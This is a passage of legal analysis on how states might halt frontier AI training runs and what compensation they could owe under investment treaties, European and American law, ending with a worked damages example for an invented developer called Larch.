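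A finding can also stand in for research the government has not done. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016) quotes the Uruguay tribunal, which called membership of the tobacco convention "important if not indispensable" for this purpose. A small country that hosts a foreign cluster but has no institute for testing AI could make the same argument. It would still have to connect the finding to the run it halted. If an international body concluded that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power were dangerous, the government would need evidence that this run would exceed that amount. Without that evidence, it would be in the same position as Hesse when it shut the Biblis reactors after Fukushima.

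The more specific an international finding is, the more investors who put in money after it will struggle to say that a halt surprised them. The World Heritage Convention gave SPP no specific warning about the pyramids, because Egypt could choose which sites to nominate, whereas the Dutch government had told the owners of coal plants fairly precisely what they had to do. A UN report that only called frontier AI risky would be closer to the Egyptian example. If the report named a capability and recommended that states stop runs likely to produce it, a developer that later started such a run would be in much the same position as the Dutch plant owners.

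The state may also owe less if it loses. The World Heritage listing limited the period for which SPP could claim profits, but Costa Rica's later environmental laws did not reduce the price of Santa Elena. The two results are compatible because the tribunal in the Egypt case was considering a forecast of future sales, while Costa Rica owed the market price on a single day. A halted developer would ask for the market value of its unfinished model on the day of the halt. The state would prefer a forecast that ended on the day a binding international ban took effect.

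A finding that was already public would lower even the market value, since a buyer would pay less for a model that governments might soon forbid anyone to finish. The developer could object that the state should not profit from its own threats. Many investment treaties support that objection by setting the value just before news of the expropriation became public. The objection would be less convincing if an independent body had caused the fall in price, unless the government had asked that body for the finding in order to justify a halt.

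### Reading an investment treaty alongside other rules

Promises such as fair and equitable treatment are so vague that their meaning often depends on what else the tribunal considers. Article 31(3)(c) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of "relevant rules of international law" that apply between the parties. If two states had an investment treaty and had also joined a treaty on dangerous AI training, a tribunal could use the AI treaty to decide what fair treatment of a developer means.

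Article 31(3)(c) would not oblige the tribunal to consider an advisory report, because a report is evidence and not a rule. A state could still use the report to prove that a danger existed.

The rule must also apply to both states that made the investment treaty. Customary international law normally does, since it binds states without their signature. In the Uruguay award, published by ICSID, the tribunal used Article 31(3)(c) to bring in customary law on fair treatment. It could not easily have done the same with the tobacco convention, which Switzerland had not ratified, and it used the convention as factual background instead. Switzerland still had not ratified the convention in March 2026, when parliament rejected a proposal to begin ratification, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *En Suisse, le Conseil national bloque la ratification de la Convention-cadre* (2026).

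Treaties with many members raise a harder problem. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel considered European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The European side relied partly on an international biosafety protocol that the United States had not joined. The panel held that Article 31(3)(c) covers only rules that bind every party to the treaty being interpreted. It added that other treaties could still help establish a word's ordinary meaning.

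On that strict reading, a state sued under the Energy Charter Treaty could rely on an AI treaty only if every Energy Charter member had joined it, which is very unlikely. Some lawyers would ask only whether the sued state and the investor's home state had joined. That seems more sensible, because otherwise a single country could stop all the others from reading the two treaties together. But it could give the same promise different meanings for investors from different countries. Arbitrators are free to follow either view.

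Arbitrators can use Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only to interpret the investment treaty. If the investment treaty plainly says that the state must pay for an expropriation, they cannot use the article to set that requirement aside because an AI treaty requires training halts.

### When a finding works against the government

If an international body recommends outside testing of large models and a government halts their training altogether, the developer will quote the recommendation to show that experts thought a milder measure was enough. Gary Born used similar reasoning in his dissent on Uruguay's single-presentation rule, and Canada faced the same problem when its PCB ban went further than the Basel Convention required.

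The government's best reply comes from the other two arbitrators in Uruguay's case, who held that a state may be the first to adopt a rule that has a rational basis. This may be enough to show that the halt was fair, but it is less likely to persuade a tribunal that the burden was proportionate, which the government may also have to show if it relies on its police powers to avoid paying for a near-total loss. The government would need its own evidence that testing alone would have left the danger in place.

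Governments may also be tempted to rely on a finding instead of hearing the developer. Hesse's failure to hear RWE was enough on its own to make the Biblis order unlawful. A government can sometimes correct such a failure afterwards, as Canada did in the lindane case, but it would have to be willing to lift the halt if the developer proved right.

Encouraging investment after a warning is even riskier, as Colombia found when it kept encouraging Eco Oro after banning mining in its high wetlands. If a government received an alarming report from a UN panel in March and signed an agreement in June to host a training cluster, it would struggle to argue in September that the report had given the developer fair warning.

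In *Micula v. Romania* (2013), Romania had offered tax incentives to companies that invested in a poor region. It withdrew most of them early, in 2005, because they conflicted with EU rules it had to meet before it could join. The arbitrators accepted that Romania had a good reason, but a majority found that it had defeated the investors' legitimate expectations and had failed to warn them in time. They awarded the investors roughly $250 million, including interest.

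The government would answer that general encouragement is not a promise. That argument succeeded against Barnwell's owners in an American court, and the Dutch government won partly because it had attached conditions to its support for coal. A ministry that wants AI investment should therefore mention the finding in its agreement with the developer and say that a halt remains possible.

A state that uses an international finding as a pretext probably hurts its case more than if it had no finding, as Canada's defence of its PCB ban suggests. A commercial motive alongside a real danger does not necessarily defeat the state's defence, since Canada won the lindane case even though its canola growers stood to gain. But mixed motives could be expensive for a state that relies on a security clause, as India found when it cancelled the satellite contract.

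A finding can also cause trouble for a government that decides not to halt training. Suppose the government has its own experts study an international warning, then announces that training may continue because the risk is acceptable. If it orders a halt six months later, the developer will cite the announcement as evidence. Germany was entitled to reverse its nuclear policy in 2011, but it later paid three utilities for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes.

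Those payments were a small part of the 2021 settlement, so the risk of changing course should not lead a government to halt training too early. It could allow training for a fixed period, say that it will review the evidence at the end, and avoid suggesting that the matter is closed. It should also prepare for a finding that favours the developer. The international study on reprocessing did not help Barnwell's owners, partly because they never asked the regulator to resume work on their licence. A developer that applied to resume training on the day a favourable report came out would be in a much better position.

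### Bosphorus: a state with no choice

In April 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council ordered states to impound aircraft in which Yugoslav owners had a controlling interest. A European Community regulation repeated the order. Bosphorus Airways had a four-year lease on a plane from Yugoslav Airlines, and Ireland's transport minister impounded it that May. The company said it had done nothing wrong. It lost about three years of its lease and received no compensation.

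The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Ireland had not violated the company's right to property. In the full judgment, published on BAILII, the judges treated the impounding as a control on the use of property rather than a deprivation of it, even though the company had lost most of its lease. A developer that rented chips for a fixed term and was then ordered to stop training could expect the same classification, which would make compensation harder to claim under the European Convention on Human Rights.

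Ireland won mainly because it had no discretion. The European regulation was directly binding, and the European Court of Justice had confirmed that it covered this aircraft. The judges also found that the regulation did not allow the Irish courts to award compensation. They presumed that a state respects the Convention when it only carries out its duties as a member of an international organisation, provided the organisation protects fundamental rights in a comparable way. An applicant can overturn the presumption by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in its case.

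The binding rule therefore made Ireland's impounding lawful and was also the reason nobody had to pay. But three parts of the reasoning would limit its use in a case about AI.

The UN resolution was not part of Irish law, so the minister needed the European regulation as a legal basis. A government that received a binding UN decision on AI training would likewise have to check whether its own law allowed it to carry out the decision.

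The presumption also covers only what the rule strictly requires, and the judges said that a state remains fully responsible for anything beyond that. If an international agreement obliged states to "take appropriate measures" against dangerous training, a government that chose a one-year halt would have to defend that choice without the presumption. It would have much less to defend if an international decision required it to stop a specific training run.

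The judges presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention because the European Community had courts that protected property and other rights. Six judges agreed with the result but doubted that the Court should approve a whole legal system in the abstract. A new international AI agency would probably not have its own courts. If developers had no way to contest the agency's findings, a state that followed those findings could not expect the same presumption.

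Arbitrators have given similar weight to a state's lack of choice. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a Belgian company complained that Hungary had ended a long-term contract to buy electricity from the company's power plant. The European Commission had decided that such contracts were unlawful state aid. The tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible merely for obeying a binding Commission decision. Romania had a weaker defence in *Micula* because it was not yet an EU member and had withdrawn the incentives to become one.

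### Kadi: a binding listing without a hearing

In October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. The listing was binding on UN members. EU officials never told Kadi the evidence against him, and several governments argued that judges had no power to review a measure that only carried out a UN decision.

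The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution, and that international agreements cannot override the basic rights on which EU law depends. It noted that the UN Charter lets each state choose how to carry out the Security Council's resolutions under its own law.

The judges did not require the EU to warn Kadi before the first freeze, since a warning would have given him time to move the money. But the EU should have told him the reasons as soon as possible afterwards and let him respond, and in seven years it had done neither. The judges therefore found that it had violated his rights to a defence and to a court and, for the same reason, his property rights. They accepted, however, that freezing the assets of terrorist suspects could be justified in principle.

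The judges annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi but kept it in force for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. They said the freeze might still prove justified. The EU had to pay his legal costs, but he had not asked for damages in this case and received none.

An AI regulator could borrow the argument about surprise if it feared that a developer would copy its model weights to another country before officials arrived. The argument would be weaker if the regulator were worried only about the training itself, because a cluster of many thousands of chips is much harder to move than money. In either case, the regulator should give the developer its reasons within days.

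The state should also obtain the evidence behind the finding. After the 2008 judgment, the EU sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, then froze his assets again. In July 2013 the Court ruled against the EU a second time, because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations in the summary. An international AI body might base a finding on confidential tests or intelligence from a member state. A government that could not show any of this evidence to a judge, even in a closed hearing, might lose even if the finding was correct.

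The results in *Bosphorus* and *Kadi* can be reconciled by looking at whether the affected party had a chance to be heard. Bosphorus Airways knew exactly why Ireland had kept the aircraft, and it had argued its case in the Irish courts and in Luxembourg before it went to the European Court of Human Rights. Kadi had no comparable chance to answer the accusation. The UN committee decided by consensus among governments, and the listed person could not take part in its procedure. A binding finding can therefore excuse a state for complying with it, but an EU court will still expect someone to have heard the developer.

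A state cannot argue that an advisory finding forced it to act, since it can decline to. But because the government has to make its own decision, it is more likely to collect evidence, consider milder measures and speak to the developer, all of which would help it in court. Canada's lindane review is a good example.

### Article 103 and the duty to pay

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. Lawyers generally accept that this rule also covers binding Security Council decisions, because the Charter requires members to carry them out. If the Council ordered states to halt certain training runs, a state would have to comply even if doing so broke a promise in an investment treaty.

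This would give the state a strong answer to the claim that the halt itself was unlawful. It would not necessarily excuse the state from paying, because a government can both stop a training run and compensate the developer. The two duties would conflict only if the Council had forbidden payment or made it impossible. The Santa Elena tribunal reasoned similarly about Costa Rica's environmental duties, though the case did not involve Article 103.

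The Council could settle the matter by writing a bar on claims into the resolution. It did something similar in 1991, when it told states to ensure that nobody in Iraq could win a claim over contracts that the sanctions had affected. That clause covered the target of the sanctions and people claiming through it. A clause that denied compensation to every AI developer and its shareholders would be much wider, and countries with large AI industries would have good reason to oppose it. They might prefer an agreement to share the cost of compensation among states.

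Article 103 would carry most weight with arbitrators, who apply international law. Britain relied on it in *Kadi*, and the European Court of Justice replied that annulling an EU measure would not challenge the priority of the UN resolution in international law. That is logically correct but uncomfortable for governments, because the Security Council could oblige an EU country to keep a halt in place while a court in Luxembourg annulled the EU regulation that imposed it.

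### Why a treaty cannot displace the US Constitution

American courts would largely agree with the judges in *Kadi*. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and a military court convicted her of murder without a jury. The government argued that the trial was valid because Britain had agreed to let American military courts handle such cases.

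The Supreme Court ordered her release. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with another country can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Only three other justices joined that opinion, and two more agreed with the result on narrower grounds, but the principle is now well established. If the halt was a taking, the United States would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment and could not avoid it by pointing to an AI treaty or a Security Council decision.

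A treaty could still help to make the halt lawful. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, after lower courts had rejected an earlier law passed without a treaty. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described the treaty power so broadly that critics tried to amend the Constitution in the 1950s, according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*. In *Reid*, Black distinguished the bird case because the treaty had not conflicted with any specific constitutional prohibition. Congress can probably regulate large training runs under its power over commerce, so it would seldom need to rely on the treaty power.

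An international finding would be less useful to a president acting without Congress. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out economic sanctions that the Security Council has ordered, but it concerns dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. It would be a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas with its own money.

The finding could also be evidence in a takings case, though it could not override the Fifth Amendment. It might support the government's argument that the training run was a public nuisance, which could defeat a claim even for a total loss. The Barnwell court accepted that there was a danger to the public without a finding against the plant itself, so a judge would presumably give at least as much weight to a finding by an international body that had tested the developer's own model.

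*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows that American courts can uphold an international commitment without deciding who pays for it. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. The Supreme Court upheld the president's power to suspend the lawsuits, but said that a company that believed the suspension had taken its property could seek compensation in the Court of Claims, whose successor would hear a halted developer's claim today.

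## A worked example: one halted training run under three legal systems

In this invented example, a government halts a training run at Larch, an AI developer worth $60 billion. Just before the order, a buyer would have paid $3.0 billion for the unfinished run and the freedom to complete it. Afterwards, the saved copy of the model is worth $0.4 billion, because Larch can still build a smaller product from it. Larch has spent $1.2 billion on the run, including $0.3 billion after the government formally promised to support the run. It has also lost $0.1 billion on idle chips, after subtracting what it earned by renting them out. The halt is permanent unless stated otherwise.

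Larch's $1.2 billion is a realistic amount for a leading developer to have spent on an unfinished training run in 2026. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. One of its methods multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a comparable run would have cost about $1.7 billion a year later.

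The $0.1 billion figure for idle chips is fairly low. At $2 an hour, $1.2 billion pays for 600 million chip-hours, or about four months on 200,000 chips. If those chips did nothing, Larch would lose $9.6 million a day, or $0.1 billion in under 11 days, so it must have found other work for them quickly. If the government had halted every developer in the country, and Larch had recovered only half its chip costs over six months, it would have lost almost $0.9 billion.

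### United States: $2.6 billion or nothing

Larch's run lost $2.6 billion, which is 87% of the run's $3.0 billion value but only about 4% of the company's $60 billion value. If the court looks at the run alone, the loss is just above the 85% that has often satisfied judges in takings cases. If it looks at the whole company, Larch will almost certainly lose on this factor. The same loss would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's value, which *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) put at $965 billion after a funding round.

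Larch would struggle to persuade a court to measure its loss against the run alone. If the judge added $60 million of other property, the loss would fall below 85%. Adding $2.2 billion would bring it down to 50%, and 200,000 advanced chips would probably be worth more than that. Larch would have a somewhat better argument if it rented the chips, because the cluster would then belong to someone else.

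Larch also could not rely on the rule for total losses, because it still has a model worth $0.4 billion. Even with a loss of 87%, the government could argue that it was preventing a danger and that Larch should have expected regulation.

If Larch won anyway, the court would normally award the lost market value plus interest, so the claim is worth either about $2.6 billion or nothing. After the Barnwell ruling, the $0.3 billion that followed the government's promise would make little difference, unless the promise was a contract that Larch could enforce separately.

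### Germany: the money spent after the promise

In Germany, the $2.6 billion loss would not be an expropriation, because nobody acquired the model or the chips. Larch could still challenge the law as disproportionate, but if it won, it might get an exemption or a longer transition period instead of money.

Larch's strongest claim is for the $0.3 billion, provided that parliament had written the promise into law before Larch spent the money. Larch would also have to show how much of the $0.3 billion became worthless. The saved model is worth a third of everything Larch spent on the run. If a third of the $0.3 billion also kept its value, the wasted part would be $0.2 billion.

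In 2021, the utilities received about half of what they had requested for frustrated investments. A similar compromise would give Larch between $100 million and $150 million, or around 5% of its loss.

If a ministry had ordered the halt without adequate legal authority, Larch could also seek compensation for its wider losses, as RWE did after the Biblis shutdown.

### What a treaty tribunal could award

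Now suppose a foreign company owns all of Larch and can bring a treaty claim. The tribunal might reject an expropriation claim for the same reason as an American court, because Larch has kept about 96% of its value. But the owner could still win if the government had treated it unfairly. The tribunal would then have to value the resulting loss, and most investment treaties do not say how to do that.

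Arbitrators usually start from the *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów* (1928), a dispute over a factory that Poland had seized from German companies in Upper Silesia. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that compensation should undo the harm as completely as it can, leaving the injured party where it would probably have been if the state had acted lawfully. Lawyers call this full reparation.

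For Larch, that means estimating what the finished model would have earned. The usual method is discounted cash flow, which reduces each future year's profit to allow for delay and risk. Suppose Larch expected a profit of $1.8 billion in the model's first year and $2.16 billion in its second, after which newer models would replace it. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the calculation is:

$1.8 billion ÷ 1.2 + $2.16 billion ÷ 1.2² = $1.5 billion + $1.5 billion = $3.0 billion

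The saved model is still worth $0.4 billion, and subtracting that leaves a claim of $2.6 billion. Larch might try to add the $0.1 billion for its idle chips. A tribunal should allow this only if the forecast had already deducted the cost of the cluster, since otherwise Larch would be claiming profits that leave out the cost of the chips needed to earn them.

The alternative is to ignore the forecast and return the money that Larch wasted:

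$1.2 billion spent − $0.4 billion still in the saved model + $0.1 billion for idle chips = $0.9 billion

Larch would argue that $1.2 billion is too low a starting point because it leaves out the smaller experiments that came before the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and for about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If Larch's final run accounted for a similar share, its research computing would have cost between $5 billion and $12 billion. It could claim only the cost of experiments done for this run, minus the value of anything it learned and could use again. Few developers are likely to keep accounts that separate these costs clearly.

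### Why tribunals hesitate to award future profits

Changing a single assumption can greatly change a forecast. If a rival had released a better model after a year, Larch might have lost all of its second-year profit. The run would then have been worth $1.5 billion, and the claim would fall from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. If the arbitrators instead counted both years' profit but applied a 40% discount rate because they considered the project risky, the claim would be about $2.0 billion.

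An article by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, allows compensation for loss of profits only "insofar as it is established". The World Bank's 1992 investment guidelines recommend discounted cash flow for "a going concern with a proven record of profitability". Larch is a going concern because it has sold earlier models, but it may never have made a profit, and the unfinished model has no record at all.

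Tribunals have disagreed about projects at this stage. Bear Creek, a Canadian mining company, used discounted cash flow to value a project in Peru that had never operated. The tribunal was not convinced that the project could make a profit and awarded only the $18.2 million the company had spent, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2019) explains. In *Tethyan v. Pakistan*, the arbitrators forecast 56 years of profits from an unbuilt mine. FTI Consulting's *The ‘Modern’ DCF Valuation Approach* (2024) gives the award as $4.1 billion, and it came to almost $6 billion with interest and costs.

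Clara López, a law lecturer, criticises the Tethyan award in IISD's *Dealing with Uncertainty*. She argues that discounted cash flow works when past results show how likely different outcomes are, but that nobody can calculate those odds for a mine at the exploration stage. In her view, paying the investor as if the mine existed would leave the investor better off than if the state had kept its promises. She recommends valuing the project from past spending and genuine sales of stakes in it.

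Her objection has less force against Larch's technical forecast. By her account, perhaps one in 10,000 mineral finds becomes a mine, whereas AI developers can predict roughly how much a model will improve with more computing power. But the profit depends on what customers will pay for the improvement, and developers are much worse at predicting that.

Signed contracts with customers for the new model would help Larch most. The tribunal in *Stati v. Kazakhstan* generally required either a long record of profit or binding contracts that established the expected revenue, according to the law-firm website International Arbitration. A recent offer from another company to buy the run would also be better evidence than a forecast.

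Larch could also cite the *Devas* award against India, in which the majority used discounted cash flow to value a technology company that had not yet made a profit. But one arbitrator dissented on damages because he thought the method invited speculation about such a company. Without contracts or an offer, Larch should expect compensation closer to $0.9 billion than $2.6 billion.

Interest could add substantially to either sum. The Santa Elena award against Costa Rica implied compound interest of about 6.4% a year. At that rate, if Larch waited six years, as Philip Morris did in its case against Uruguay, $2.6 billion would grow to $3.8 billion and $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. The International Law Commission is now studying compensation, and one of its members, Oyarzábal (2026), questioned in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* whether states should pay compound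 interest at all. He also said that discounted cash flow is not settled law and supported a safeguard against crippling awards. That safeguard would make little difference to the United States but could matter to a small country that hosted Larch's cluster.

### An international ban and a security defence

Suppose that, soon after the halt, a binding international decision makes it unlawful to continue runs like Larch's. Larch can then no longer recover its forecast profits, just as SPP could not after the pyramids became a World Heritage site, and its claim falls from $2.6 billion to the $0.9 billion in wasted costs.

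The date of the ban would matter. If Larch could show that it would have finished the run before the ban took effect, and the ban covered only training, it could have lawfully sold the finished model and could still claim some of its profits. If the ban came before the halt, the state could argue that Larch would have had to stop anyway and that the halt cost it nothing.

A ban might also reduce the saved model's value. Larch could then argue that it had wasted more than $0.9 billion, but the state would reply that the ban had caused the additional loss.

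A security defence could reduce both versions of the claim. If the tribunal followed the *Devas* majority and attributed 60% of the halt to security, Larch would receive 40% of its loss, which is $1.04 billion if measured by the profit forecast or $0.36 billion if measured by costs. Under a stricter clause like the one in *Deutsche Telekom*, the defence might not reduce the claim at all. Under a self-judging clause, Larch would probably get nothing.

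### From six months to permanent

A shorter halt can still destroy much of the run's value. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If the value of Larch's run fell just as fast, it would be worth about $0.84 billion after six months ($3.0 billion × 0.53²). After about nine and a half months, it would be worth no more than the $0.4 billion Larch could get for the saved model on the first day. A halt longer than that would cost Larch no more than a permanent one, apart from the cost of idle chips.

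The table compares the results under a treaty, assuming that the claim succeeds and leaving out interest:

| Scenario | Award for lost value | Award for wasted costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permanent halt | $2.60 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Permanent halt, 60% for security | $1.04 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Permanent halt, then a binding ban | None | $0.90 billion |
| Permanent halt, ban and 60% for security | None | $0.36 billion |
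| Six-month halt | $2.16 billion | $0.46 billion |

The six-month figures are probably too high. Larch could add new techniques when it resumed, and prices might fall more slowly if its rivals had to stop too. If the run kept two-thirds of its value, the loss would be $1.0 billion. A tribunal that compensated only wasted costs would then award just the $0.1 billion for idle chips, because the unfinished run would still be worth more than Larch had spent on it.

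The PCB and Lake Tahoe cases suggest that liability is also harder to prove when a halt is temporary. If an American court found a temporary taking, it would usually award the property's rental value for the months of the halt, which might be much less than the fall in the model's value.

### Designing a halt that costs less

A government can avoid the $0.3 billion claim by not promising to support training that it may soon have to stop. Germany's short-lived extension of reactor lifetimes led to similar claims. Any agreement to support Larch's run should therefore specify which test results would trigger a halt.

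The government should publish the same trigger for the whole industry before developers commit their money. Early warning helped the Dutch government defend its coal ban in court. If Larch had known the trigger, it could have planned a smaller run or tested the model earlier. Under the reasoning in *Kadi*, the government probably need not give advance notice of the order itself if Larch could use that time to copy its weights abroad.

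It should then hear the developer within days, to avoid Hesse's mistake at Biblis. Even if all of Larch's chips stood idle during a week of hearings, the delay would cost about $67 million, far less than a possible award of $2.6 billion.

Allowing transition time can reduce the loss itself, and it also helped the Dutch government in court. If the danger would come from releasing the model, letting Larch finish the run under supervision would preserve much of the $2.6 billion. Preserving that money would not justify the risk if the training itself was dangerous.

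If the government treated developers equally by halting every comparable run, Larch would lose the arguments that succeeded in the PCB and TDC NET cases. More developers could sue, and Larch's chips would be harder to rent out, but its model would lose less value because its domestic rivals could not overtake it.

Finally, the law that authorises the halt should include a procedure for compensation. In the Chorzów case, the PCIJ said that a state that expropriates lawfully owes the property's value at the time of the taking, plus interest, and that a state that does so unlawfully may owe more. If a tribunal treats the halt as an expropriation, a working procedure would help the government argue that it was lawful. The procedure also needs to take effect, which Germany's 2018 compensation law never did.

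A better law would take effect on the same day as the halt. It could quickly pay Larch its $0.9 billion in audited costs and let an independent valuer award more if Larch had firm evidence of profits. In return, it could require Larch and its foreign owner to give up their other claims. They could refuse the offer and pursue the full $2.6 billion, but might wait many years and receive nothing.
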